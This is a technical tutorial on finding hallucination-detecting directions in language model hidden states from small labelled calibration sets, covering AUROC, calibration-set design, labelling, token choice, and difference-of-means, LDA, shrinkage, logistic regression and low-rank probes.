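# Finding hallucination directions in model hidden states from few labelled examples, and testing whether they transfer

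## Hidden states, directions and kinds of hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it produces fluent text that is false or that its source material does not support. The wording seldom reveals the error, since a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. Some researchers therefore look at the numbers a model computes while it processes text, to find a pattern that differs between correct and hallucinated answers. The simplest such pattern is a direction, a fixed list of numbers that, combined with the model's internal numbers for an answer, gives one score. Calculating the score takes little compute but requires access to the model's internals. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) point out in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that this restricts outside users to models with openly available weights.

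### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the list one layer at a time, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The model uses the last layer's version to compute probabilities for the next token. A hidden state is the list for one token at one layer. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studies two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), hidden states range from 2,048 numbers for a model with 3 billion parameters to 5,120 for one with 14 billion.

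A hidden state can reflect only its own token and the tokens before it, so researchers often use the one at an answer's final token, which can reflect the question and the whole answer. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. It converts both into lists of numbers and processes them together, and its hidden states have the same form as a text-only model's.

A direction is a list of numbers of the same length as a hidden state. An answer's score is the dot product of the two lists, which is found by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Suppose hidden states had three numbers instead of thousands, and the direction were (1, −2, 0.5). An answer with the hidden state (3, 1, 2) would score 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, and one with the hidden state (1, 2, 2) would score 1 − 4 + 1 = −2. If hallucinated answers tend to score high on this direction, the first answer is more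 likely to be hallucinated. The sign is a convention, and in some papers high scores indicate correct answers instead. A common way to get a direction from labelled examples is to subtract the average hidden state of the correct answers from the average of the hallucinated ones.

Many papers use the term "probe" rather than "direction". A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states while the model stays unchanged. A linear probe takes the dot product of a hidden state and a direction, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. The probe in *Grounding Probes* rescales the hidden states, compresses them and applies logistic regression, but these steps reduce to a single dot product that takes under half a millisecond. A probe can also have several layers, but it can then compute the answer itself, which makes it harder to tell what the hidden states already contained.

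### AUROC and cosine similarity

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a direction separates hallucinated answers from correct ones. It equals the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random correct one. For example, if two hallucinated answers score 2 and −1 and two correct answers score 1 and −2, there are four ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. The hallucinated answer scores higher in every pair except −1 and 1, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the direction tends to score correct answers higher than hallucinated ones.

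Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a cut-off. Flagging every answer that scores above 0 gets two of the four labels right, while raising the cut-off to 1.5 gets three right. The AUROC is 0.75 in both cases. Azaria and Mitchell saw this difference when they tested a classifier on 245 sentences written by the language model OPT-6.7b. Using the last layer and the standard cut-off of 0.5, they got an accuracy of only 62%, although the AUROC was 0.76. The classifier ranked the sentences fairly well, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. When they used 30% of the sentences to choose a better one, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. A classifier with a good AUROC therefore still needs a suitable cut-off, and choosing one takes labels as well.

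The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. The directions (1, −2, 0.5) and (2, −4, 1) have a cosine similarity of 1 because the second is twice the first. The dot product of (1, −2, 0.5) and (2, 1, 0) is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so they are perpendicular. Moving a hidden state along (2, 1, 0) therefore doesn't change its score on (1, −2, 0.5). For example, moving (3, 1, 2) to (5, 2, 2) leaves the score at 5 − 4 + 1 = 2.

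The angle between two directions matters for transfer, meaning how well a direction performs on data not used to fit it. Suppose each of two datasets gives a direction, computed by subtracting the average hidden state of its correct examples from that of its hallucinated ones. If the first direction is used to score the second dataset, the gap in average score between hallucinated and correct examples equals the dot product of the two directions. At a cosine of 0 there is no gap. Small cosines need careful interpretation because almost any two directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues put the expected absolute cosine between two random directions in about 4,000 dimensions at roughly 0.013. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore far larger than chance would produce, but still a weak alignment.

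### Three kinds of hallucination

What counts as a hallucination depends on what we check the text against. A factual error conflicts with the world. For example, Azaria and Mitchell report that in March 2023 GPT-4 completed "Pluto is the smallest" with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false whatever else the prompt contained.

An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to the text supplied to the model. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001, but the model answers 1998, the correct year. A detector of unsupported statements should flag this answer, but a detector of factual errors should not.

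*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) narrows "hallucination" further, to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. By this definition, if a model's training data ends in September 2023, its answer that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but not a hallucination. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply when only the developer can search the training data. Studies of hidden states often use the term more loosely and label answers as correct or incorrect.

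For vision-language models, the reference is an image. Early work focused on object hallucination, where the model mentions an object that is not in the image, and later work added other kinds. *HalLoc* (2025) also covers wrong attributes (a "white shelf" that is some other colour), wrong relations between objects (a "mirror above the sink" that hangs elsewhere) and wrong descriptions of the whole scene. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still covers only objects in image captions, because these have the clearest labels.

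A direction fitted to one of these kinds need not detect another. In the Google example, the same answer can have opposite labels under two definitions, so no single score can match both. Even factual errors may not form one group. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. Some wrong answers draw on knowledge about the subject much as correct answers do. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia is a plausible example. The hidden states for such an error may resemble those for a correct answer, whereas an answer with no link to the subject stands out. Measurements also suggest that a direction may not transfer. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the cosines between directions from different datasets were about 0.12, compared with 0.85 between directions from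 two halves of one dataset.

### Where the idea came from

The search for such directions began with truth rather than hallucination, and without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took yes-no questions and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version had to be true and the other false, though the method did not know which was which. They subtracted the average hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the final word itself would not be the most obvious difference. Then they fitted a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising

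(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the right-hand term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

Across ten datasets, the unsupervised method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. These averages cover five of the six models because the sixth had been trained on much of the test data. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, well above the unsupervised method. The unsupervised method also did not identify which end of its direction meant "true", and Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two readings. A probe fitted to one dataset often worked on others, even when the task changed from judging product reviews to answering questions, and sometimes a single pair of statements was enough to find a usable direction.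 They did not test models that were actively lying, questions outside the yes-no format or questions without a clear-cut answer.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) constructed settings in which unsupervised methods of this kind picked up some other prominent feature of the text instead of knowledge. Lee and colleagues (2026) retested the original method on pairs of factual and hallucinated texts, and it averaged an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The retest was not quite fair, because it dropped the yes-no format that was part of the original design, but the result suggests that truth is not reliably the easiest pattern to find without labels.

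Azaria and Mitchell, who first posted their paper in April 2023, trained a small neural network on hidden states to classify sentences as true or false. They used 6,084 labelled sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. Each time, they trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so the classifier could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with LLaMA2-7b. Showing OPT-6.7b a few labelled statements and asking it to judge the next one gave at most 57% accuracy on any topic.

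Azaria and Mitchell's test on model-written text was much smaller, with 245 sentences from OPT-6.7b, and the results were weaker. They suspected that the sentences partly explained this. For instance, all three human judges had marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although it is true in winter. The study covered only English and processed each sentence separately, while a real answer may mix true and false statements. It also did not examine whether a supplied document supported the output.

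Other researchers had found that the classifier also failed on statements containing the word "not", and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) started from this weakness. A probe that fails this way may have learned something that merely accompanies truth, such as how strongly "Beijing" is associated with "China". Marks and Tegmark wrote simple, uncontroversial statements from templates ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), added negated versions and examined the hidden states of three LLaMA-2 models. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters.

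The clusters did not always separate in the same direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions, so a direction fitted to one would have misclassified the other, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in a common direction. Fitting a probe to both sets of statements together helped. In both larger models, probes trained only on these number comparisons classified translations of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy.

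Marks and Tegmark also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states, or removing it, while the model runs. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction computed by subtracting averages over the city statements scored 0.77, while one from logistic regression on the same data scored 0.13. In the largest model, the two directions scored 0.58 and 0.55.

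These results are the strongest of the three studies, but they come from the narrowest material. The statements were so simple that the experiments could not separate "true" from "commonly believed", and nobody had yet tried images. The study also excluded question answering, so "What country is Paris in? France" did not count as true or false, although many hallucinations take this form.

In the same month, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to concepts such as honesty and power-seeking. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) later offered one explanation for why a model would develop a truth direction, using a one-layer toy model. In its training data, true statements tended to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so telling them apart helped the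 model predict what came next. The model memorised individual facts first and only much later began to separate true statements from false ones linearly. If real training data has the same pattern, a truth direction is a by-product of predicting text and may not cover every kind of error a user cares about.

The early work did not establish how few labels are enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained on about 4,600 to 5,500 labelled sentences at a time. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report that fifty labelled questions are enough and that a hundred do no better. But their detector reached an AUROC of only 0.693, and the paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The other open question is whether a direction that works on the dataset it came from also works on a new task, in a different model or on a photograph.

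## Choosing and labelling the calibration examples

Researchers compute a direction from a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled examples. They have to decide what counts as a hallucination, where the texts come from, who labels them and which token's hidden state to use. Any of these choices can determine whether the direction works, yet papers sometimes omit them. For example, Azaria and Mitchell did not specify which token they used. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), who repeated their experiments in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, had to look in the code to learn that it was the last token.

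### What to count as a hallucination

The definition of hallucination should follow from the detector's intended use. If a system answers from supplied documents, its detector needs examples of unsupported answers. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, built such a set from SQuAD v2, which pairs questions with Wikipedia passages that do not always contain the answer. When the answer was missing, they labelled LLaMA-2-7B's reply a hallucination if the model made up an answer and grounded if it said the passage did not contain enough information.

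A model answering without a supplied text can be wrong because it never learned the fact, or because it fails to produce a fact that it gives correctly at other times. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separate these two cases in *HACK*. They used about 24,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA and about 23,000 search queries from Natural Questions. For each question, they collected six short answers from each of three models, one by always taking the most probable token and five by random sampling. The models answered about 66% of the TriviaQA questions correctly all six times, about 30% never, and less than 4% between one and five times. On Natural Questions the proportions were roughly reversed.

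Simhi and colleagues treated questions the model never answered correctly as gaps in its knowledge. They asked the questions it had reliably answered correctly again with a different prompt, such as an instruction to be accurate or a request from a hesitant user, and looked for wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful.

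To check the distinction, they tried to correct both kinds of error by steering. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only where the model can already produce the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the other errors. This difference supports the distinction, but most errors on known questions remained, and in one condition on Natural Questions the two rates were close, at 7% and 5%.

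If all the wrong answers in a calibration set come from gaps in knowledge, the direction may miss errors on familiar questions, such as the Arctic fox one. A set with both kinds of error gives a direction somewhere between those each kind would give alone, depending on their proportions.

Refusals also need a labelling rule. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, left them out because they are easy to classify as incorrect. A direction fitted with refusals among the hallucinations could score well just by detecting phrases like "I don't know". Statements that are neither true nor false raise a similar problem. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, gave these statements their own label and found, across 16 models, that their signal differed from the signals for true and false statements. Putting them in either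 class would therefore mix a different signal into the direction.

### Paired texts or the model's own answers

Many calibration sets pair a correct text with a hallucinated one for the same question. The model reads these texts but did not write them. The main advantage of pairing is that the topic of the question cancels out. Suppose a model answers geography questions well and opera questions badly. Most of its wrong answers will be about opera, so a difference of means computed from its own answers will partly separate opera from geography. If every question comes with one correct and one hallucinated answer, opera contributes equally to both averages, and subtracting them removes it. Public datasets also supply such pairs already labelled.

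A direction fitted to other people's sentences may not work on the model's own. Lee and colleagues tested this in a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe fitted to paired examples reached an AUROC of 0.943 on other paired examples. They then used the difference of means from the pairs to score 817 answers written by the model (447 factual, 370 hallucinated), and the AUROC was 0.477. Chance alone moves an AUROC by about 0.02 in a sample of this size, so the direction did no better than guessing. A second direction, computed from the model's own answers, had a cosine similarity of −0.095 with the paired direction.

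The drop from 0.943 to 0.477 slightly overstates the loss, because 0.943 comes from a full probe and 0.477 from a difference of means. A fairer comparison is with the 0.815 that a difference of means scored on pairs in the base version of the same model. The pilot also covers only one model and one dataset. Lee and colleagues give no AUROC for a probe fitted to the model's own answers, so we can't tell whether those answers contained a good direction that the pairs missed or hardly any usable direction at all.

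Servedio and colleagues addressed the same problem by making the texts more realistic in steps. They began with Azaria and Mitchell's statements, whose false versions were made by random substitution and could be absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Their reproduction with Llama 2-7b matched the original accuracy of 0.83.

Next they used the model to choose more plausible falsehoods. For each true statement, they listed every alternative the source table allowed and computed each version's perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. If the true statement was not among the most probable tenth, they assumed that the model hadn't learned the fact and dropped it. For each remaining statement, they sampled a false version whose perplexity was at most 10% higher than the true one's. In "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", the random method had replaced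 Ta with Cs, and the new method replaced it with Tm. On the new statements, the accuracy of Llama 2-7b's classifier fell to 0.74 when they trained it on the old statements and to 0.77 when they trained it on the new ones. The plausible examples made up for the smaller size of the new set, which had only about 1,600 statements, roughly a quarter as many as the old one.

In the last step, the model wrote the sentences itself. Servedio and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. This gave about 5,000 sentences, such as "Guinevere's husband was King Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". Even when they trained and tested on such sentences, average accuracy was at most 0.59 for Llama 2-7b and 0.58 for OPT-6.7b, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Choosing a better cut-off did not help, and questions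 from two other datasets gave similar results.

This result is a reason for caution about template statements, but it doesn't show that examples from the model's own output are useless. Orgad and colleagues labelled the unrestricted answers of four models and reached AUROCs above 0.8 on the same dataset. Servedio and colleagues reported accuracy, which is not directly comparable to AUROC, and used different models, but their selection of questions probably also contributed to the difference. They kept only questions that had both right and wrong answers, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising hard questions. They also appear to have fed each answer back to the model without its question, whereas a detector would normally be given both.

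There is also evidence in favour of simple statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on them generalise well to question answering, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated. The pilot by Lee and colleagues is still a good reason to test a paired direction on at least some of the model's own answers before relying on it.

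Collecting own-output examples takes more work, partly because errors can be scarce. In experiments by Simhi and colleagues, the changed prompts produced errors on 4% to 6% of the known questions from TriviaQA and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. For Gemma-2-9B, one kind of prompt yielded only about 600 hallucinations on known facts from 24,000 TriviaQA questions. They sampled equal numbers from each class, up to 1,000. Salehmohamed and colleagues instead kept all their examples and gave the hallucinated ones more weight in training, in proportion to the imbalance. A difference of means needs no such weighting because it averages each class separately, but the average of the smaller class will be noisier.

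A calibration set built for one model may also not suit another. Simhi and colleagues measured how much their models overlapped in the questions they got wrong despite being able to answer them correctly. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets), pairs of models scored only 0.09 to 0.16. The researchers also report, without giving figures, that a probe trained on examples not specific to a model was worse at detecting that model's hallucinations than a probe trained on the model's own examples.

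The exact wording of the prompt seems to matter less. Different kinds of prompt led the same model to fail on different questions, with an overlap of 0.29 to 0.47. Yet when Simhi and colleagues trained a linear probe on answers from one kind of prompt and tested it on another, it came within 5% of a probe trained on the target prompt. This is encouraging when you can't predict how users will phrase their requests. But the model, dataset and short-answer format stayed the same, so the result is little evidence of transfer to new tasks.

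Sampling several answers per question can combine the advantages of both approaches. If we keep only questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer, and take equal numbers of each from every question, the correct and wrong answers cover the same topics and are all still written by the model. However, we have to discard many questions. In the six-answer test by Simhi and colleagues, only 3% to 5% of questions had both correct and wrong answers, although more samples and more randomness would raise that share.

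### Who assigns the label

Paired datasets come with labels, but someone or something has to judge the model's own answers, and some of the judgements will be wrong. Suppose a fraction e of the answers labelled hallucinated are really correct, and the same fraction of those labelled correct are really hallucinated. If the mistakes are random, the difference between the two labelled averages is

[(1 − e)μ_H + eμ_C] − [(1 − e)μ_C + eμ_H] = (1 − 2e)(μ_H − μ_C),

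where μ_H and μ_C are the true averages of the hallucinated and correct answers. With 10% errors the difference is 20% shorter but points the same way. Random mistakes therefore do limited harm, mostly by requiring more examples. Systematic mistakes can change the direction itself. If a rule tends to reject long correct answers, for example, those answers end up in the hallucinated average and the direction partly measures length.

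String matching compares an answer with a reference answer. It takes almost no compute and works best on short answers. Simhi and colleagues checked 40 answers that exact matching had marked as hallucinations and found one that was essentially correct. A sample of 40 is too small to rule out an error rate of 10%, and this one can't show how often matching accepted wrong answers. Matching worked less well with models trained to follow instructions, which often phrased a correct answer differently or gave no answer. Simhi and colleagues then added filters for synonyms, shared word stems and small spelling differences, which removed between 10% and 45% of the supposed hallucinations. They describe the filters as very harsh, so some of the removed answers were probably real errors.

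Matching can also be too lenient. If the reference answer is "Hartford", a response that begins "The answer is not Hartford" would be marked correct because it contains the word. Reference lists also contain mistakes. One TriviaQA question asks who had a hit with "Kiss You All Over". The answer is the band Exile, but the accepted alternatives include "Banishment" and "Transported for life".

A second language model can judge the answers, allowing for differences in wording. Servedio and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the question, the answer and the reference list, along with three worked examples. They acknowledge that more thorough human checking would be useful. Salehmohamed and colleagues labelled each answer in two ways. They used a rule that accepted an answer if it contained a reference answer or was close to one in meaning, as measured by a separate model. They also used Mistral-7B-Instruct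 to judge whether the passage fully supported the answer.

The rule and the judge often disagreed over answers that were close to the reference but went beyond the passage, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a hallucination. Salehmohamed and colleagues trained their probes on the judge's labels, which no person checked. A high AUROC on these labels shows that the hidden states predict the judge's verdicts, including any consistent mistakes.

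Labelling by hand is slow, but it is feasible for a calibration set of one or two hundred answers. People make mistakes too, as Azaria and Mitchell's human judges did with the sentence about sunshine in Lima. For larger sets, a reasonable compromise is to have a judge model label every answer and have people check a random sample of both its "correct" and its "hallucinated" labels.

### Which token to read

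Hidden states are usually taken from the last token, but a long answer may have moved on to another topic by then. Orgad and colleagues instead looked for the exact answer tokens, which are those that would alter whether the answer is correct if they were changed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens of "Hartford". They trained a linear probe at each position and chose its best layer using separate validation data. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for two models on TriviaQA, Winobias (where the task is to identify whom a pronoun refers to) and a set of mathematics problems.

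| Model and dataset | End of question | Last generated token | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

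The exact answer token was best in every case, though for Llama on TriviaQA the gain over the last token was only 0.02. Finding this token takes an extra step, both when fitting the direction and when using it. Orgad and colleagues had an instruction-following model pick out the answer after seeing a few examples. The method also assumes that the response contains one short answer, which may not be true of a summary or an essay.

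The results for the end of the question are surprisingly good, given that the model had not yet written anything. A probe at this position can warn a user before the answer appears. But if we sample ten answers to one question, the hidden state at the end of the question is the same for all ten, so the probe can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. It can only estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers to every question, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. This may partly explain why Servedio and colleagues, who selected questions with about that balance, got such low accuracy.

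Probes at later tokens may also use information from the question. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) blocked the flow of information from the question's key words in 12 models and observed how a probe's predictions changed. It concludes that the signal can reach the probe by two routes, one that depends on the question and one that depends on the generated answer itself. A direction that relies on the first route may fail when right and wrong examples differ only in the wording of the answer.

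Averaging the hidden states over the whole response avoids having to choose a token, but it can dilute a signal that is present in only a few tokens. Salehmohamed and colleagues tested several probes on 5,000 held-out answers. One that averaged over both tokens and layers had an AUROC of 0.744, one that averaged over tokens but kept the layers separate had 0.807, and the best probe that kept both separate had 0.858. The better probes were also larger networks, so averaging may explain only part of the difference. The average will also vary with the length of the answer if it includes the zeros that researchers often use to pad short answers to a fixed length.

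### A short procedure

1. **Match the format of use.** Collect answers from the model you want to monitor, with the kind of prompt and sampling settings it will have in practice. Keep the question and any supplied document in the context when you record the hidden states. If you start from paired texts, set aside some of the model's own answers to test the direction on.
2. **Write down the labelling rule first.** It should cover refusals, partly correct answers and answers that are true but unsupported. Record which token you read and how you found it.
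3. **Split by question, not by answer.** "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Guinevere's husband was King Arthur" are almost the same example. If one is in the calibration set and the other in the test set, a probe can succeed by remembering the fact. Lee and colleagues describe splits that balance the labels, but balance alone does not keep all the answers to a question together.
4. **Keep a test set untouched.** Choose the layer, the token and the cut-off using only the calibration questions, if necessary by dividing them again. Score the test questions once, after all these choices are final.

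## Computing a direction and choosing a layer

Once every calibration example has a label and a hidden state, the simplest direction to compute is the difference of means. With μ_H and μ_C for the average hidden states of the hallucinated and correct examples, it is

δ = μ_H − μ_C.

A hidden state h has the score δ·h, and a reasonable first cut-off for classifying answers is δ·(μ_H + μ_C)/2, the score of the point halfway between the averages. Researchers often rescale δ to length 1, since multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

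### What to subtract from what

The difference of means picks up everything that differs on average between the two groups, so the choice of comparison group matters. Armstrong and colleagues compared two options on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with four possible answers each. For 50 calibration questions, they ran the model on the question with the correct answer, with each wrong answer and with no answer at all. They took the hidden state at the last token each time and scaled it to length 1. Writing h(Q, A) for the result, they computed two differences for each question:

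- correct minus no answer: h(Q, correct) − h(Q, nothing)
- correct minus wrong: h(Q, correct) − the average of h(Q, wrong) over the wrong answers

Averaging each difference over the 50 questions gave two directions, on which high scores indicate correct answers. Each direction was tested on new questions by choosing the answer with the highest score. The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of the usual one, which chooses the answer the model gives the highest probability. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

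| Model | Highest probability | Correct minus no answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

Adding any answer to a question changes the hidden state a lot, and the answer's correctness changes it a little more. Subtracting the no-answer state leaves both changes in the direction, and the larger one dominates. That direction hardly helps to choose between the four candidates, because they all contain an answer. Subtracting the hidden states of the wrong answers instead cancels the change they share with the correct one.

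Consistency across questions would have been a misleading way to choose between directions here. Armstrong and colleagues divided the length of the averaged difference by its typical spread across questions. This ratio was 27 to 60 for correct minus no answer and only 8 to 15 for correct minus wrong, although correct minus wrong was the better direction. Random differences also give a ratio well above zero. With 50 questions and the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma-2-2B hidden state, they would give about √(2304/50) ≈ 6.8, compared with the 10.1 reported for that model's correct-minus-wrong direction.

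The one exception to the pattern was layer 12 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, where the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 and correct minus no answer did slightly better than correct minus wrong (58.0% against 53.2%). Armstrong and colleagues suggest that this layer merges the two concepts. However, they also report that choosing the candidate with the *lowest* correct-minus-wrong score at this layer was right 54.0% of the time. Unless candidates tie, the highest and lowest scores can't both pick the right answer to the same question, so the two accuracies can't add up to more than 100%. They add up to 107.2%, so a computing error seems at least as likely an explanation.

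### Allowing for noise

The difference of means ignores how much hidden states vary within each class. Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers and follow a normal distribution in each class, with variances of 4 and 0.25 and no correlation. Let δ be (2, 1). For any direction w = (w₁, w₂), the scores then follow a normal distribution too, and

AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2V)), where V = 4w₁² + 0.25w₂².

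w·δ is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, V is the variance of the scores within a class, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The 2 appears because AUROC compares two random scores, one from each class, and their variances add.

If we use δ as the direction, the gap is 5 and V is 16.25, so the AUROC is Φ(5/√32.5) = Φ(0.88) ≈ 0.81. The direction (0.5, 4) has the same gap, but V is 5, so the AUROC is Φ(5/√10) = Φ(1.58) ≈ 0.94.

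The class averages differ by 2 in the first number and by 1 in the second, but the first number is much noisier. Its standard deviation is 2, so the classes are one standard deviation apart. The second number has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the classes are two standard deviations apart. The difference of means gives the first number twice the weight of the second. Using the second number alone would give an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.81 for the difference of means. The direction (0.5, 4) comes from dividing the gap in each number by that number's variance, which gives 2/4 and 1/0.25.

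Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does this in general. Its direction is

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of the variances within each class and of how each pair of numbers varies together. If both classes are normal with the same Σ, no other direction has a higher AUROC.

LDA also uses correlations. Suppose both variances are 1, the correlation is 0.8 and δ is (1, 0). The second number has the same average in both classes, so it cannot separate the classes on its own. The LDA direction is still proportional to (1, −0.8), because the noise in the two numbers tends to rise and fall together, and subtracting part of the second removes noise from the first. This raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88.

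Σ is hard to estimate. To estimate it, we subtract from each hidden state the average of its own class, multiply every pair of numbers in the result, and average the products over the examples. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer than 4,096 examples, the estimate has no inverse and the formula fails. Somewhat more examples are still not enough. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) derives how well LDA works when the number of dimensions d is comparable to the number of examples n. Errors in the estimate of Σ multiply the separation between the classes, measured in standard deviations, by √(1 − d/n). With twice as many examples as dimensions, here 8,192, this factor is still only 0.71.

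Shrinkage makes LDA usable with less data. It adds a constant λ to every variance before inverting:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix. Without it, a combination of numbers that happens to vary very little in the sample can get an enormous weight. When λ is zero the formula is plain LDA, and as λ grows the direction approaches the difference of means. In the first example, λ = 1 gives (0.4, 0.8) and an AUROC of 0.90, between the other two. That example assumes that we know Σ, so shrinkage can only do harm there. When Dobriban and Wager simulated 500 examples with 500 dimensions, plain LDA did poorly, while a small positive λ worked well if the dimensions were strongly correlated. We can choose λ by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting on part of the calibration set and testing on the rest.

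A correction for noise in one dataset may be wrong for another. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the corrected direction, Σ⁻¹δ, only to classify new statements from the same dataset, and used the plain difference of means for other datasets. The plain difference transferred about as well as logistic regression in the larger models they tested, but worse in the smallest.

### Logistic regression with a penalty

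Logistic regression finds its direction by optimisation and never estimates Σ. It looks for the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + ‖w‖²/(2C).

Σᵢ sums over the examples, and yᵢ is 1 for a hallucinated example and −1 for a correct one. The sum is small when hallucinated examples score well above zero and correct ones well below. The last term is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. A smaller C means a stronger penalty.

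The penalty is essential for small calibration sets. If there are fewer examples than numbers in a hidden state, some direction will almost always separate the calibration examples perfectly, even when the labels are random. Making w longer then keeps reducing the sum, so without a penalty there is no best solution. With a very strong penalty, the direction approaches the difference of means, as it does in LDA with a large λ. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression gives the LDA direction with unlimited data, no penalty and the same covariance in both classes.

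Before fitting, researchers usually standardise the hidden states by subtracting each number's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both of which must be computed from the training examples only. This matters because the penalty treats all weights alike, whatever the scale of the numbers they multiply. Standardising also helps the optimiser. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which tests probes on mixed Hindi and English, reports that fitting on unscaled hidden states converges extremely slowly. Standardising can improve the difference of means as well, although it can't correct for correlations. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, it changes the direction to the equivalent of (0.4, 2) if the classes are of equal size, which brings the AUROC to 0.939, compared with 0.943 for LDA.

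Lee and colleagues raised the AUROC on instruction-tuned models from 0.935 to 0.957 by strengthening the penalty, lowering C from 1 to 0.001. The formula adds up the errors over all examples, so the same C gives a stronger penalty when there are fewer examples. Lee and colleagues used thousands, so someone with a hundred should choose C again by cross-validation.

### Low-rank methods

Reducing each hidden state to a few numbers before fitting also limits how much a small sample can distort the result. Singular value decomposition (SVD) of the centred hidden states finds the k perpendicular directions along which they vary most. A logistic regression then uses only the k scores on these directions, so it fits k + 1 unknowns, including the constant, rather than thousands. The probe in *Grounding Probes* works this way and reduces to the single direction S⁻¹Wv, where S is the diagonal matrix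 of standard deviations, W holds the k directions as columns and v holds the k fitted weights.

SVD ignores the labels, so it may keep variation in topic or sentence form and discard the difference we want. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, the top SVD direction lies almost along the noisier number and has an AUROC of about 0.77, lower than that of the difference of means.

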